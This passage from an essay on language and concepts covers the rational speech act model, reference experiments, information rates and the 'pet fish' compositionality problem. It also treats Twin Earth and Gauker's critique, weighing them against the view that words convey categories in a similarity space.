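Inference can also change which concept a word conveys. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the cinema, and she replies that she is tired. Almost everyone is tired to some degree, so the encoded meaning hardly answers his question. Peter takes her to mean that she is too tired to want to go. This concept is narrower than the one "tired" encodes, and relevance theorists call it an ad hoc concept because he builds it for the occasion. Sometimes the intended concept is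 very different from the word's usual one, as when a man in *Grounding in communication* (1991) refers to his feet as "my dogs".

Ad hoc concepts are a bigger problem for the categorisation account than implicatures. A defender of the account can say that the listener decodes the message first and then adds an implicature such as "not all of them". But if the category a word expresses changes from one use to the next, two people could have identical categories for "tired" and still need inference to work out what Mary means by it.

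Relevance theory seldom predicts how strongly a listener will prefer one interpretation to another, because nobody has a general way to measure effort or useful conclusions. Goodman and Frank make this complaint about informal theories of implicature generally, and they favour a quantitative model.

### Three faces

The rational speech act (RSA) model treats speaking as a choice that the listener tries to explain. In Goodman and Frank's main example, the speaker and listener both see three faces. One has neither a hat nor glasses, one has only glasses, and one has both. One of the three is the speaker's friend, and the speaker can say either "My friend has glasses" or "My friend has a hat".

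The model has three parts. A literal listener knows only what the words mean, a speaker chooses words with this listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons about the speaker:

P_Lit(w|u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

P_S(u|w) ∝ exp(α log P_Lit(w|u)) = P_Lit(w|u)^α

P_L(w|u) ∝ P_S(u|w) P(w)

Here w is a face, u is an utterance, and P(w) is the probability that w is the friend before anyone speaks. α measures how strongly the speaker prefers informative utterances. With α = 1 and three equally likely faces, the calculation is as follows:

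1. The literal listener rules out every face of which the utterance is false. "Glasses" leaves two faces with a probability of 1/2 each, and "hat" leaves one face with a probability of 1.
2. A speaker whose friend has only glasses can truthfully say only "glasses", so she says it with probability 1. If her friend has both, "glasses" has a weight of 1/2 and "hat" a weight of 1. Dividing by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.
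3. On hearing "glasses", the pragmatic listener multiplies the speaker's probability of saying it by the prior probability of each face. This gives 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for the face with only glasses and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for the face with both. Dividing by their total, 4/9, gives 3/4 and 1/4.

| | Neither | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, after "glasses" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
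| Literal listener, after "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "glasses" | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic listener, after "glasses" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The listener starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The word's literal meaning alone reduces this to 1 bit. Reasoning about the speaker as well reduces it to 0.81 bits, even though the word and the category it stands for are the same in both cases.

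The result depends heavily on the situation. If α is 4 instead of 1, meaning the speaker tries much harder to be informative, the probability of the glasses-only face rises to 0.94. If the listener already thought the friend was three times as likely to have a hat and glasses as only glasses, it falls to 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all the faces are equally likely but the speaker could just as easily have said "glasses but no hat", because her not saying so counts against the glasses-only face. If the longer phrase has half as much weight because it takes more effort to say, the probability is 0.6. Eliatamby and Tieu (2026) note that outside such a context, "My friend has glasses" implies nothing about hats.

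Goodman and Frank also extend their model so that the listener infers the meaning of a word along with the state of the world. If "tall" meant taller than eight feet, "Bob is tall" would be very informative but almost certainly false. If it meant taller than three feet, the sentence would be true but useless. A listener who balances informativeness against likely truth arrives at a threshold in between, which is different for trees than for people. This is close to a mathematical version of an ad hoc concept, and "tired" could be treated in the same way.

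### How well the model fits listeners

In *Ad-hoc scalar implicature in adults and children*, Stiller, Goodman and Frank (2011) tested 24 adults and 24 children aged three to five with the faces and with similar sets of houses, beds and pasta. A puppet asked the children to find his friend. Both adults and children chose the item with only the named feature more often than chance. Children of this age usually fail to infer "not all" from "some". Goodman and Frank cite a study in which most five-year-olds accepted that some of the horses had jumped over a fence when all of them had. The children's difficulty may therefore be with words like "some" rather than with inference in general.

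Stiller and colleagues then replaced each missing feature with a different one, such as a baseball cap instead of a bare head. The logical structure of the choice was the same, but another 24 adults did no better than chance. The preference returned when people first saw ten pictures in which top hats were rare, and it was stronger the rarer they were. Perhaps people expect a speaker to mention a hat only where hats are unusual. But when hats are rare, the friend is also less likely to be wearing one before the speaker says anything, so the experiment doesn't prove that these listeners were reasoning about the speaker.

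A betting experiment by Frank and Goodman separated the two influences better. Participants divided $100 among several geometric shapes. Some bet on which shape a speaker was likely to refer to, before hearing any description, and others bet on which shape the speaker meant by a particular word. With the first group's bets as prior probabilities, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in the second group's bets, according to Goodman (2018). *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through a similar display of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" fits two of the shapes, but the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

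These figures describe average listeners in games with very few possible utterances. In games that required longer chains of reasoning about what the other person thinks, participants mostly performed at chance, though in one study about 15% managed a further step. Real speakers also use more words than speakers in the model. Many say "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" should be enough, perhaps because they don't trust the listener to draw the inference.

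### Names that people settle between them

The speakers in these experiments used words whose meanings everyone knew. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people refer to things that have no established word. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. The two partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures, made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

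One director first compared a figure to "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, this had become "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the placements were wrong.

There are about 479 million ways to arrange 12 figures, so specifying one takes 28.8 bits. Directors used about 490 words to do this in the first round and fewer than 100 in the last. Most of the early words evidently went into finding a way of seeing each figure that the matcher would accept, and were not needed for choosing among the figures. The matcher accepted a description straight away in 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions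 over time only if their listeners can talk back.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs compared this explanation with one based only on how much information the matcher needs. If only that mattered, descriptions should get shorter during a round, because fewer figures remain to be ruled out. In the first round they did, by 4.6 words per position. In the last round they shortened by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of alternatives fell just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs were by then relying on names they had already agreed on. That is plausible, but descriptions in the last round were only about eight words long, so they couldn't have kept shrinking by 4.6 words per position anyway.

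Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, found that even familiar words need some settling. Pairs of Glasgow students sat in separate rooms and moved through a maze on a computer screen. Neither could see the other's position, and gates blocked some of the paths. To open them, a player had to find out where their partner was and guide them to a switch that only the player could see. In 56 games, the students produced 1,396 descriptions of locations, of four kinds:

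| Type of description | Example, all for the same location | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Co-ordinate | Third row, fourth column | 23.4% |
| Line | Third line from the bottom, third box from the right | 22.5% |
| Figural | Top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

Partners tended to adopt the same type of description. Garrod and Anderson could compare two games for 20 pairs. Both partners used the same type most often in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. By chance, fewer than 30% of pairs would have done so. Pairs also differed in what they meant by a word, so one pair would use "row" or "line" only for vertical arrangements while another used the same word only for horizontal ones. Pairs who called a row in the middle "the third bottom row" tended to call the last one "the very bottom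 row", presumably because "the bottom row" was no longer clear enough.

All these students spoke English, so if general conventions had fixed the meaning of "row", the pairs would not have needed meanings of their own. The maze game is good evidence that people don't simply bring a shared code to a conversation, but weaker evidence that they reason elaborately about intentions. Garrod and Anderson suggest that talking back and forth reduces how much people have to infer, because each partner can build on the last description that worked. Once a pair has settled on a scheme, the scheme works much like one of Lewis's conventions, but only for those two people and that afternoon. Warglien and Gärdenfors cite both studies as examples of a meeting of minds.

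### How few bits are enough

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages whose syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits each. Speakers of languages with more informative syllables produce fewer of them per second, so listeners receive about 39 bits per second in all the languages, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French national research organisation CNRS. At that rate, a language with 5 bits per syllable needs 7.8 syllables a second, and one with 8 bits needs 4.9. *Professional or Amateur?* reports that sign languages seem to convey information at a similar rate.

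These bits measure how hard the next syllable is to guess, not how much the listener learns about the speaker's thoughts. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister used a stricter measure that counts only information that affects the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. By this measure, people process about 10 bits per second whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. Zheng and Meister put the input from the senses at about a billion bits per second, or 100 million times as much. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the larger figure includes everything the senses register, even if it is useless or repetitive, while the smaller one includes only what affects the task.

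The inferential view explains how so few bits can be enough. If the listener already gives an interpretation a probability of p, the speaker needs −log₂(p) bits to pick it out. That is about 10 bits if p is one in a thousand, but only 2 if the situation has already raised it to one in four. Categories also save bits, by leaving out detail the listener doesn't need, so a slow rate of speech is compatible with both accounts. Telling them apart requires knowing whether listeners end up with more detail than the words carry, as they do in the game with the three faces.

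Languages also differ in how many bits it takes to express the same content. Aceves and Evans (2021), in *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed*, compared translations of the same texts in 998 languages. They replaced each word with a binary code, giving the shortest codes to the most frequent words. The fewer bits the whole text took, the denser they considered the language. Among the 265 languages for which they had recordings of the Bible, recordings in denser languages were shorter. Aceves and Evans contrast this with earlier studies of fewer than 20 languages, which found little connection between density and speed. Their finding can still fit a constant rate of 39 bits per second, because at a constant rate a text with fewer bits takes less time. They had only one recording time per language, so some of the variation may come from differences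 between individual readers.

Words in denser languages tend to cover more meanings. English uses "play" for both football and the violin, whereas Spanish uses *jugar* for football and *tocar* for the violin, so an English listener has to rely on the rest of the sentence to tell which meaning is intended. Aceves and Evans argue that relying on context in this way is worthwhile because people can think of what to say, and understand it, faster than anyone can pronounce it. They expect speakers of denser languages to depend more on inference, but they didn't measure inference itself.

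### Where inference starts

Defenders of categorisation can reply that inference has to start from what words mean. In the RSA model, it starts from the literal listener, who knows which faces "glasses" and "hat" apply to. If these words were meaningless sounds, the literal listener would give each face a probability of 1/3 after hearing either of them. The speaker would then have no reason to prefer one sound to the other, and the pragmatic listener would also give each face a probability of 1/3. Further rounds of reasoning would change nothing. Goodman, one of the model's inventors, accepts that understanding has to start from conventional, literal meaning, even when the speaker is exaggerating or using a metaphor.

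The claim is sound for words but too strong for communication in general, since pointing works without a conventional meaning, and drawing can too. *A Grounded and Naturalistic Approach to Language Invention* (superspeeg, 2025) describes simulated agents that communicated by making marks on a canvas. Agents that merely reacted to the marks struggled for thousands of rounds of training. Agents that reasoned about what the other could draw, and how it would look, communicated accurately within 300 rounds. Their drawings gradually became abstract symbols with settled meanings, although nobody had given the agents a vocabulary. But the agents had already learned to respond differently to different kinds of things, and a crude drawing helped only because it looked more like one kind than another. They therefore needed categories and similarity to communicate, even though they started without shared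 labels.

A literal meaning also does not have to be a region of a continuous space. The model of the three faces does not use distance, and requires only that "glasses" be true of some faces and false of others. Inference could start equally well from a word for a relative, defined by rules of descent. The reply therefore establishes that most inference depends on conventional meaning, but not that conventional meanings are regions of a continuous space, as the categorisation account claims.

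The two accounts fit together more closely for colour words. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives an example from a game in which a speaker had to identify one of three colours and used "blue" for a colour that most people would call purple if they saw it alone. *Colors in Context* (2017) applies the RSA model to such games, combining learned meanings for colour descriptions with reasoning about the speaker and listener.

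Suppose, for example, that 20% of people call a bluish purple "blue" when they see it alone and 80% call it "purple", while everyone calls a second shade "purple". The speaker wants the listener, who can see both shades, to choose the first. A literal listener who hears "blue" will certainly choose it, but one who hears "purple" will choose it with a probability of only 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. With α = 1, the speaker therefore says "blue" with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.44), or 69%. Adding the second shade more than triples the use of "blue" for the first, even though the underlying categories stay the same.

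The speaker's rule in RSA is almost the same as the one Zaslavsky and colleagues derived for an optimal vocabulary, q(w|m) ∝ q(w) × 2^(−βD). If the speaker has one exact thing in mind, the divergence D is −log₂ of the probability that the listener gives to that thing, so 2^(−βD) is that probability raised to the power β. Their rule then becomes the RSA rule with β in place of α and an added preference for common words. The main difference is that Zaslavsky and colleagues look for the vocabulary that works best over all occasions, while RSA describes how people use a given vocabulary on one occasion. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) also connects RSA with the theory of compression.

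In a model that combines categories with inference, categories still have to explain why a speaker can use "blue" for a bluish purple but not for an orange, even when that would be convenient. They also help to explain why a matcher who has never seen a particular tangram figure can make sense of "ice skater". The listener then infers which of several possible things the speaker means. Fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed people one chip at a time, so people didn't have to distinguish it from another chip. The survey therefore records the meanings from which inference starts, but not necessarily the words people would choose for a listener looking at two shades of purple.

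## Meanings that similarity may not capture

If inference starts from what words conventionally mean, we still need an account of those meanings. A region of colour space is a good candidate for the meaning of "blue", but critics of the categorisation account argue that most other meanings can't be regions. The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, and words like "not" and "must" don't seem to name regions. What "water" refers to may depend on chemistry that nobody can perceive. Some philosophers also doubt that speakers have concepts in mind before they put them into words.

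### Pet fish

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three labels for the same three categories, but they report different events. A listener must therefore use the order of the words as well as the words themselves to work out what the sentence means. *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* (2015) states the general principle, which linguists call compositionality, that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how grammar combines them. People need compositionality to understand sentences they have never heard before.

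In *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore used this principle to argue that concepts can't be prototypes. People can keep forming new concepts out of old ones, so concepts must be compositional, and prototypes aren't. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) gives the usual example, which goes back to earlier work by Fodor. A typical pet is furry and warm, and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these things. Someone who knew only the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" couldn't work out the prototype for "pet fish".

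The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the same problem in 1981. According to *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012), people rate a guppy as a very typical pet fish but as neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. In fuzzy set theory, a thing can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1, but it can't belong to a combination of two categories more than it belongs to either one. If a goldfish scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, it can score at most 0.5 as a pet fish, but people would give it something like 0.9.

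This objection is weaker against the view that concepts are regions than against the view that they are prototypes. Suppose that on some dimension pets lie between 0 and 6 and fish between 4 and 10, so that the middles of the two regions are at 3 and 7. A guppy at 5 is some way from both middles, but it is in the middle of the overlap, which runs from 4 to 6. If being typical means being near the middle of a region, the guppy should be a typical pet fish. To find the overlap, the listener needs to know where the regions end. The prototypes for "pet" and "fish" don't determine this by themselves, but the boundaries could come from the prototypes of neighbouring categories, such as "farm animal" for "pet" and "bird" for "fish".

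Typical pet fish may still not lie in the middle of the overlap. Most pet fish are small and live in tanks, and people know this from having seen them, not from combining what they know about pets with what they know about fish. A defender can answer that the phrase only has to determine which things are pet fish, and that people learn from experience which of those are typical. This is a good answer, but a defender who gives it accepts Fodor and Lepore's main point, that people combine something other than prototypes.

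The concepts people combine need not be represented geometrically. *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (2018) uses logical rules with probabilities attached. The rule that fish live in water has no exceptions, so it overrides anything that is only typical of pets. The framework also distinguishes the main noun, "fish", from its modifier, "pet". It concludes that a pet fish is probably scaly (0.9), not warm (0.8) and not affectionate (0.8). *Concepts and Their Dynamics* uses the mathematics of quantum theory and treats "fish" as a context that changes the state of the concept "pet". *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* objects that quantum models can fit people's ratings but don't explain how people succeed in combining concepts.

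### Yellow bananas and soft apples

The overlap of two regions gives the meaning of "pet fish", but not of every phrase. White wine is pale yellow, so it isn't in the overlap between wine and white things. Gärdenfors proposes that the listener uses the noun to shrink colour space to the colours that wines can have, and "white" then picks out the palest part of that range. In "stone lion", "stone" overrides nearly everything "lion" implies except the shape. These are sensible descriptions of the meanings, but the listener has to know what to shrink and what to override in each case.

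Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017), in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, tried to make grammar supply some of this. They represent the meaning of "yellow banana" as follows:

1. Foods are points in a space that combines colour, taste and texture. A colour consists of amounts of red, green and blue light (R, G and B), each between 0 and 1, and texture runs from 0 for liquid to 1 for solid.
2. "Banana" is a convex region of this space. Its colours satisfy 0.9R ≤ G ≤ 1.5R, R ≥ 0.3 and B ≤ 0.1. Its textures run from 0.2 to 0.5, and its tastes include sweet, fairly bitter and slightly sour.
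3. "Yellow" is a region of colour space in which R ≥ 0.7, G ≥ 0.7 and B ≤ 0.5. As an adjective, it works as a filter that lets through anything with a colour in this region and blocks everything else.
4. A noun has the grammatical type n. An adjective has the type n nˡ, which means that it produces a noun if it finds another noun on its right. In "yellow banana" the types are n nˡ n. The last two cancel, leaving n, and this tells the model to pass "banana" through the filter.
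5. The result is the region in which 0.9R ≤ G ≤ 1.5R, R ≥ 0.7, G ≥ 0.7 and B ≤ 0.1, with the same tastes and textures as before.

A ripe banana with the colour (0.8, 0.9, 0.05) passes every test. An unripe one at (0.5, 0.7, 0.05) could still be a banana, but it fails the test for yellow because its colour has too little red.

"Soft" is more difficult to capture, since a soft apple is firmer than a soft banana. Bolt and colleagues define it case by case, as a texture of at most 0.35 for bananas and at most 0.6 for apples. Apples start at 0.5, so soft apples run from 0.5 to 0.6 and are at least as firm as the firmest banana. (The paper's result for "soft apple" starts at 0.4, which doesn't match its definition of an apple.) But the model requires meanings to be convex, and this definition of "soft" isn't. Halfway between a soft banana at 0.3 and a soft apple at 0.56 is a texture of 0.43, which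 is too firm for a soft banana and too soft for any apple.

Verbs connect a subject on the left with an object on the right, so the model distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The meaning of a sentence is also a region, in a space of possible events. For food, this space represents only whether an event is good or bad and whether it is surprising. The model classes "Beer tastes sweet" as bad and surprising only because Bolt and colleagues included this case in their definition of "taste", a list of five such cases. The list isn't convex either. An earlier theory by Warglien, Gärdenfors and Matthijs Westera is less arbitrary. It describes an event with a force vector and a result vector, so "push" could stand for a kind of force and "move" for a kind of change in position.

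Bolt and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, which is fair. They show that grammar can combine regions into larger regions, but they get the right combinations mostly by entering knowledge about bananas and beer by hand.

Combining words also lets a small vocabulary make finer distinctions. If four words name the quarters of the grey scale, and a second word from the same four names a quarter of that quarter, two words identify one of 16 shades. Number words are the extreme case, as *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) explains. English has a handful of simple number words and a grammar that builds "three hundred and five" as 3 × 100 + 5. Every such system names each number in its range exactly, so the listener loses no information. The balance between complexity and accuracy therefore can't explain why languages prefer one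 system to another. Researchers have had to look instead at how many words speakers must remember, how long the resulting expressions are, and how regular the grammar is. A theory that allows only one coarse label per message leaves out much of how people communicate precisely.

### Words that name no region

Bolt and colleagues admit that negation generally doesn't preserve convexity. If "grey" covers the middle of the scale, from 0.4 to 0.6, "not grey" covers both ends but not the middle, so it isn't convex. A defender can treat "not" as an operation that turns any region into its complement. That gives the right answer, but the operation isn't a region, and it applies just as well to "married" and "Tuesday" as to colour words.

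Similarly, "every A is B" is true when the set of As lies inside the set of Bs, whether the As are dogs or prime numbers. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review research on why languages nevertheless have some words of this kind and not others. If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. "Few" supports the reverse inference: if few people ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. Linguists call a word monotone if it supports inferences in one of these directions. In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple word of this type is monotone or combines two monotone meanings, as "exactly three" combines "at least three" and "at most three". A simple word for "an even number of" would be a counterexample.

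To test whether efficiency could explain this, Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) measured a listener's error by counting how many things would have to move to turn the listener's idea of the situation into the speaker's. Suppose the speaker has in mind three students who failed, four students who passed, two other people who passed and one who failed. A listener who imagines two, four, three and one in those groups has misplaced one person. The payoff is 1/(1 + distance), where distance is the number of moves, so here it is 0.5. He measured complexity by the length of a word's shortest definition in a logical language. Among artificial vocabularies, those that better balanced simplicity and usefulness also had more monotone words. The payoff still depends on distance, but that distance comes from counting people rather than from how anything looks.

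Modal words such as "must" and "may" have meanings further removed from perception. Linguists describe them by force, which is strong for "must" and weak for "may", and by flavour, the kind of consideration involved. "It must be raining", said on seeing a wet umbrella, has an epistemic flavour because it concerns evidence. "You must upload your homework as a PDF" has a deontic flavour because it concerns rules. English modals have a fixed force, but their flavour depends on context. In St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* is always epistemic, but its force varies, so it can mean either "must" or "maybe".

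| | Epistemic | Deontic |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | must, *k'a* | must, mought |
| Weak | *k'a*, mought | |

In this table, "must" fills a row, *k'a* fills a column, and the invented word "mought" covers a diagonal. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues have proposed that no language has a modal like "mought". On their proposal, a modal that can express two combinations of force and flavour can also express the combinations formed by swapping their flavours. With two forces and three flavours, a word could have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 different meanings, and the proposal rules out all but 3 × 7 = 21 of them.

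Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested the proposal on 27 languages, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report. The listener scored half a point for guessing the force correctly and half for the flavour. All the optimal vocabularies satisfied the condition, and real languages were closer to optimal than artificial ones. The results were much the same when the listener scored only for getting both right, so the explanation doesn't depend on some meanings being more alike than others.

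Calculating how much information a label conveys doesn't require a space either. The study estimated from English texts how often speakers need to express each of the six combinations of force and flavour, and these frequencies give 2.36 bits of uncertainty about which one a speaker means. A modal that specified only the force would convey 0.91 bits, and one that specified only the flavour would convey 1.53 bits. Researchers have also applied the information bottleneck to pronouns, tense and words like "this" and "that".

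In place of a perceptual space, this explanation relies on a choice of basic terms. "Mought" counts as complex because it means either weak and epistemic or strong and deontic, and its definition has to list both combinations of force and flavour. If the logical language had a basic term for that pair of meanings, "mought" would be as simple as any word can be. Goodman's odd colour word raises the same problem, and for colour the answer was that perception makes some groupings more natural than others. For modals, nobody has yet found independent evidence that people think in terms of force and flavour.

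Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that the visual system determines which colours lie between which others, whereas linguists constructed the spaces for modals and for indefinite pronouns such as "someone" and "anyone" largely from how languages use those words. In the map of indefinite pronouns, for example, a line joins two meanings if some language has one word for both, so it is unsurprising that each word's meanings are connected on the map. They conclude that a theory may need the structure of the space to explain colour words but not to explain modals. One test would be to run the same models on a distorted colour space and see whether they still predicted real vocabularies.

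This work keeps the idea that words are a good compromise between simplicity and usefulness, but gives up the idea that they compress perception. That is a large concession, because the categorisation account was supposed to explain how continuous experience gets into words, and a choice among six combinations is discrete.

Abstract nouns such as "justice" are a different problem, because they have rich content but no agreed list of basic terms. Margolis and Laurence, in *Concepts*, note that people can think about democracy, the number pi and even phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Harnad proposed that people learn such words from descriptions made of words they learned through the senses. Brain imaging fits this loosely, since *Language and Mental Imagery* reports that abstract words tend to activate the brain's language areas more than concrete words do. But a description such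 as "giving people what they deserve" has a logical structure and isn't a place in a space that contains giving, people and deserving, so Harnad's proposal can be right only if the problem of composition has a solution.

### What "water" refers to

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that perception doesn't settle the meaning even of nouns for ordinary substances, such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. This liquid looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would therefore have had the same perceptions and the same perceptual categories. Putnam held that they still meant different things by "water", because one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

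In his other well-known example, Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms. He could do this because other people know the difference and everyone else relies on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

People routinely rely on experts when they communicate. Suppose a customer who can't tell elm from beech reads that a table should be made of beech, and orders beech from a timber yard. For this customer, the two woods occupy the same region of perceptual space. If the yard sells both equally often, the word "beech" still gives the worker one bit of information about which to fetch. Speakers can therefore pass on a distinction they can't perceive, and no match between the customer's perceptual categories and the worker's could explain how.

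The cluster version of the account handles these cases better than the others. H₂O and XYZ are different points in Yudkowsky's thingspace, even if nobody has discovered how they differ. A word could point to whatever cluster the speaker's samples came from. But then the space is no longer perceptual, and what a word refers to depends on facts that perhaps none of its users know.

Warglien and Gärdenfors reject the question as Putnam asked it. They object that theories which map language onto the world leave out the people who use it. On their view, people settle what they are talking about by interacting, as when a child points at a toy until an adult looks at it too. Later successes and failures can correct mistakes, for example when customers who ordered beech complain that a timber merchant has sent them elm.

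Payoffs can reflect hidden properties, because what happens to a table depends on the wood and not on how the wood looked to the customer. But they don't always support Putnam's view that "water" had referred only to H₂O all along. If H₂O and XYZ had served every purpose equally well in 1750, no payoff would have distinguished them, and "water" would have referred to both. A defender of this reply can accept that and say the word became more precise when chemists gave people a reason to distinguish the two. This disagreement with Putnam hardly matters for explaining how people communicated in 1750.

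W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that pointing can't settle what a word refers to. Suppose a linguist is studying an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist would first have to translate the word for "same" and could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

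Similarity can't distinguish the three translations, because they all apply to exactly the same scenes. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about children does rule out many meanings, such as one covering both rabbits and teacups, but it can't separate a rabbit from its undetached parts, because the two are always present together. The payoff reply works better here than it does for Twin Earth. If two people can talk and act together all their lives without any difference between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" showing, their communication hasn't failed. Quine similarly concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right beyond what people say and do. On this view, communication can succeed, but we have to give up the idea that it reproduces one person's thought in another's mind.

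### Whether speech conveys concepts at all

On one theory of communication, a speaker has a thought made up of concepts, chooses words that express it, and succeeds if the hearer grasps the same thought. The categorisation account adds to this theory that the concepts are regions of a similarity space. The philosopher Christopher Gauker thinks that the underlying theory was a mistake from the start. In *Words Without Meaning*, a review of one of Gauker's books, Weatherson (2003) says that many people hold it without noticing that it is a theory.

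Gauker (2007), in *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts*, argued against Gärdenfors and Paul Churchland that regions can't be the components of judgments. Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, compares a perception to a thermometer reading, which measures something but doesn't pick out an object, such as a particular room, and classify it. Placing a point in a space is likewise only measuring, whereas a judgment picks out an object and classifies it, which is why it can be true or false.

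He also has an argument about learning. Suppose someone's concept of a bird is a region, and they don't recognise the first penguin they see as a bird. When somebody tells them that it is one, the region has to grow to include it, so they would now have a different concept. But what they learned was that the concept they already had applies to penguins.

A defender could say that the penguin's position in the space changes once the learner notices its wings and feathers, so that it falls inside the old region for birds. This works if somebody shows the learner the wings, but not if the learner simply takes somebody's word that penguins are birds. The cluster version has a better reply, that the region was only ever an estimate of where the cluster of birds lies, and a better estimate is still about birds. As with Twin Earth, this reply lets something outside the speaker's space decide what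 the concept is.

The same argument applies to "justice". If a concept is a region, two people who draw the boundaries of "justice" differently mean different things by the word, and they are talking past each other when they argue about whether a tax is just. Most people would say they disagree about the same thing.

Gauker argues instead that concepts are words. On his view, people and animals do much of their thinking in mental images, which are points in a similarity space with no boundaries between kinds. Speech is a tool for coordinating action, and people think in concepts only once they start to use it inwardly. Robert Briscoe found this implausible in his 2014 review of Gauker's book *Words and Images*. Whether a squirrel eats or buries something may depend on how much it resembles an acorn, and a male bowerbird may dance only for something that looks enough like a female. These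 animals seem to draw boundaries between kinds without words. So does Harnad's pigeon, which pecks one key for blue and another for green. Gauker answers that an animal's boundaries shift with its needs, whereas a concept's don't. But that is a difference of degree, since people also call fewer things "food" when they aren't hungry. Mohan Matthen, in *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image*, goes further, arguing that images already apply to some things and not others, and that this is enough to make them concepts.

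Gauker's own theory of how people use words is closer to the categorisation account than his criticisms suggest. As Briscoe describes it, a speaker remembers scenes in which people said "That's a dog" and scenes in which people said "That's not a dog". Roughly, the speaker will say "That's a dog" if the present scene lies between its two nearest neighbours in the first group but not between its two nearest neighbours in the second. Similarity and betweenness therefore still determine when people use a word, although Gauker admits that he has no empirical evidence for such processes. He denies, however, that the speaker had a concept of a dog before having the word.

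Lewis's signalling game does not need that assumption either. Its rules link signs only to states of the world and to acts, so neither player needs to have a thought that the other then acquires. Someone who accepts all of Gauker's arguments could still hold that communication works because people have matching dispositions to use and respond to labels.

Ludwig Wittgenstein began his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a game much like this one, in which a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings one. Wittgenstein suggested that for most purposes the meaning of a word is its use in the language. To follow the builder, the assistant must be able to tell slabs from beams, but must also know that "slab" is an order. In another game with the same categories, the assistant might call out "slab" to report what had just arrived. The region for slabs is the same in both games,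 so it doesn't determine whether the word is an order or a report. Some words, such as "hello" and "please", have a use but don't correspond to any region.

Yet Wittgenstein also gave similarity theorists the idea of "family resemblance". He observed that board games, ball games and card games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances like those between members of a family. In the 1970s the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis took up the phrase in their experiments on prototypes. Similarity may do much to guide how people use nouns like "game". But a chain of resemblances can extend far through the space and curve back, so it gives no reason to expect a convex region.

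### How far the damage goes

Composition is mainly a problem for the communication claim, since matching categories can't by themselves distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It counts against the word-meaning claim only if meanings are prototypes, and it doesn't affect the naming claim, because naming a colour chip doesn't require a sentence.

The word-meaning claim is false as a claim about all words, because the best explanations of logical and grammatical words, such as "every" and "must", use no perceptual space. This also weakens the communication claim, since people can hardly hold a conversation without such words. Abstract nouns are a further problem, unless descriptions can connect them with perception in the way Harnad hopes.

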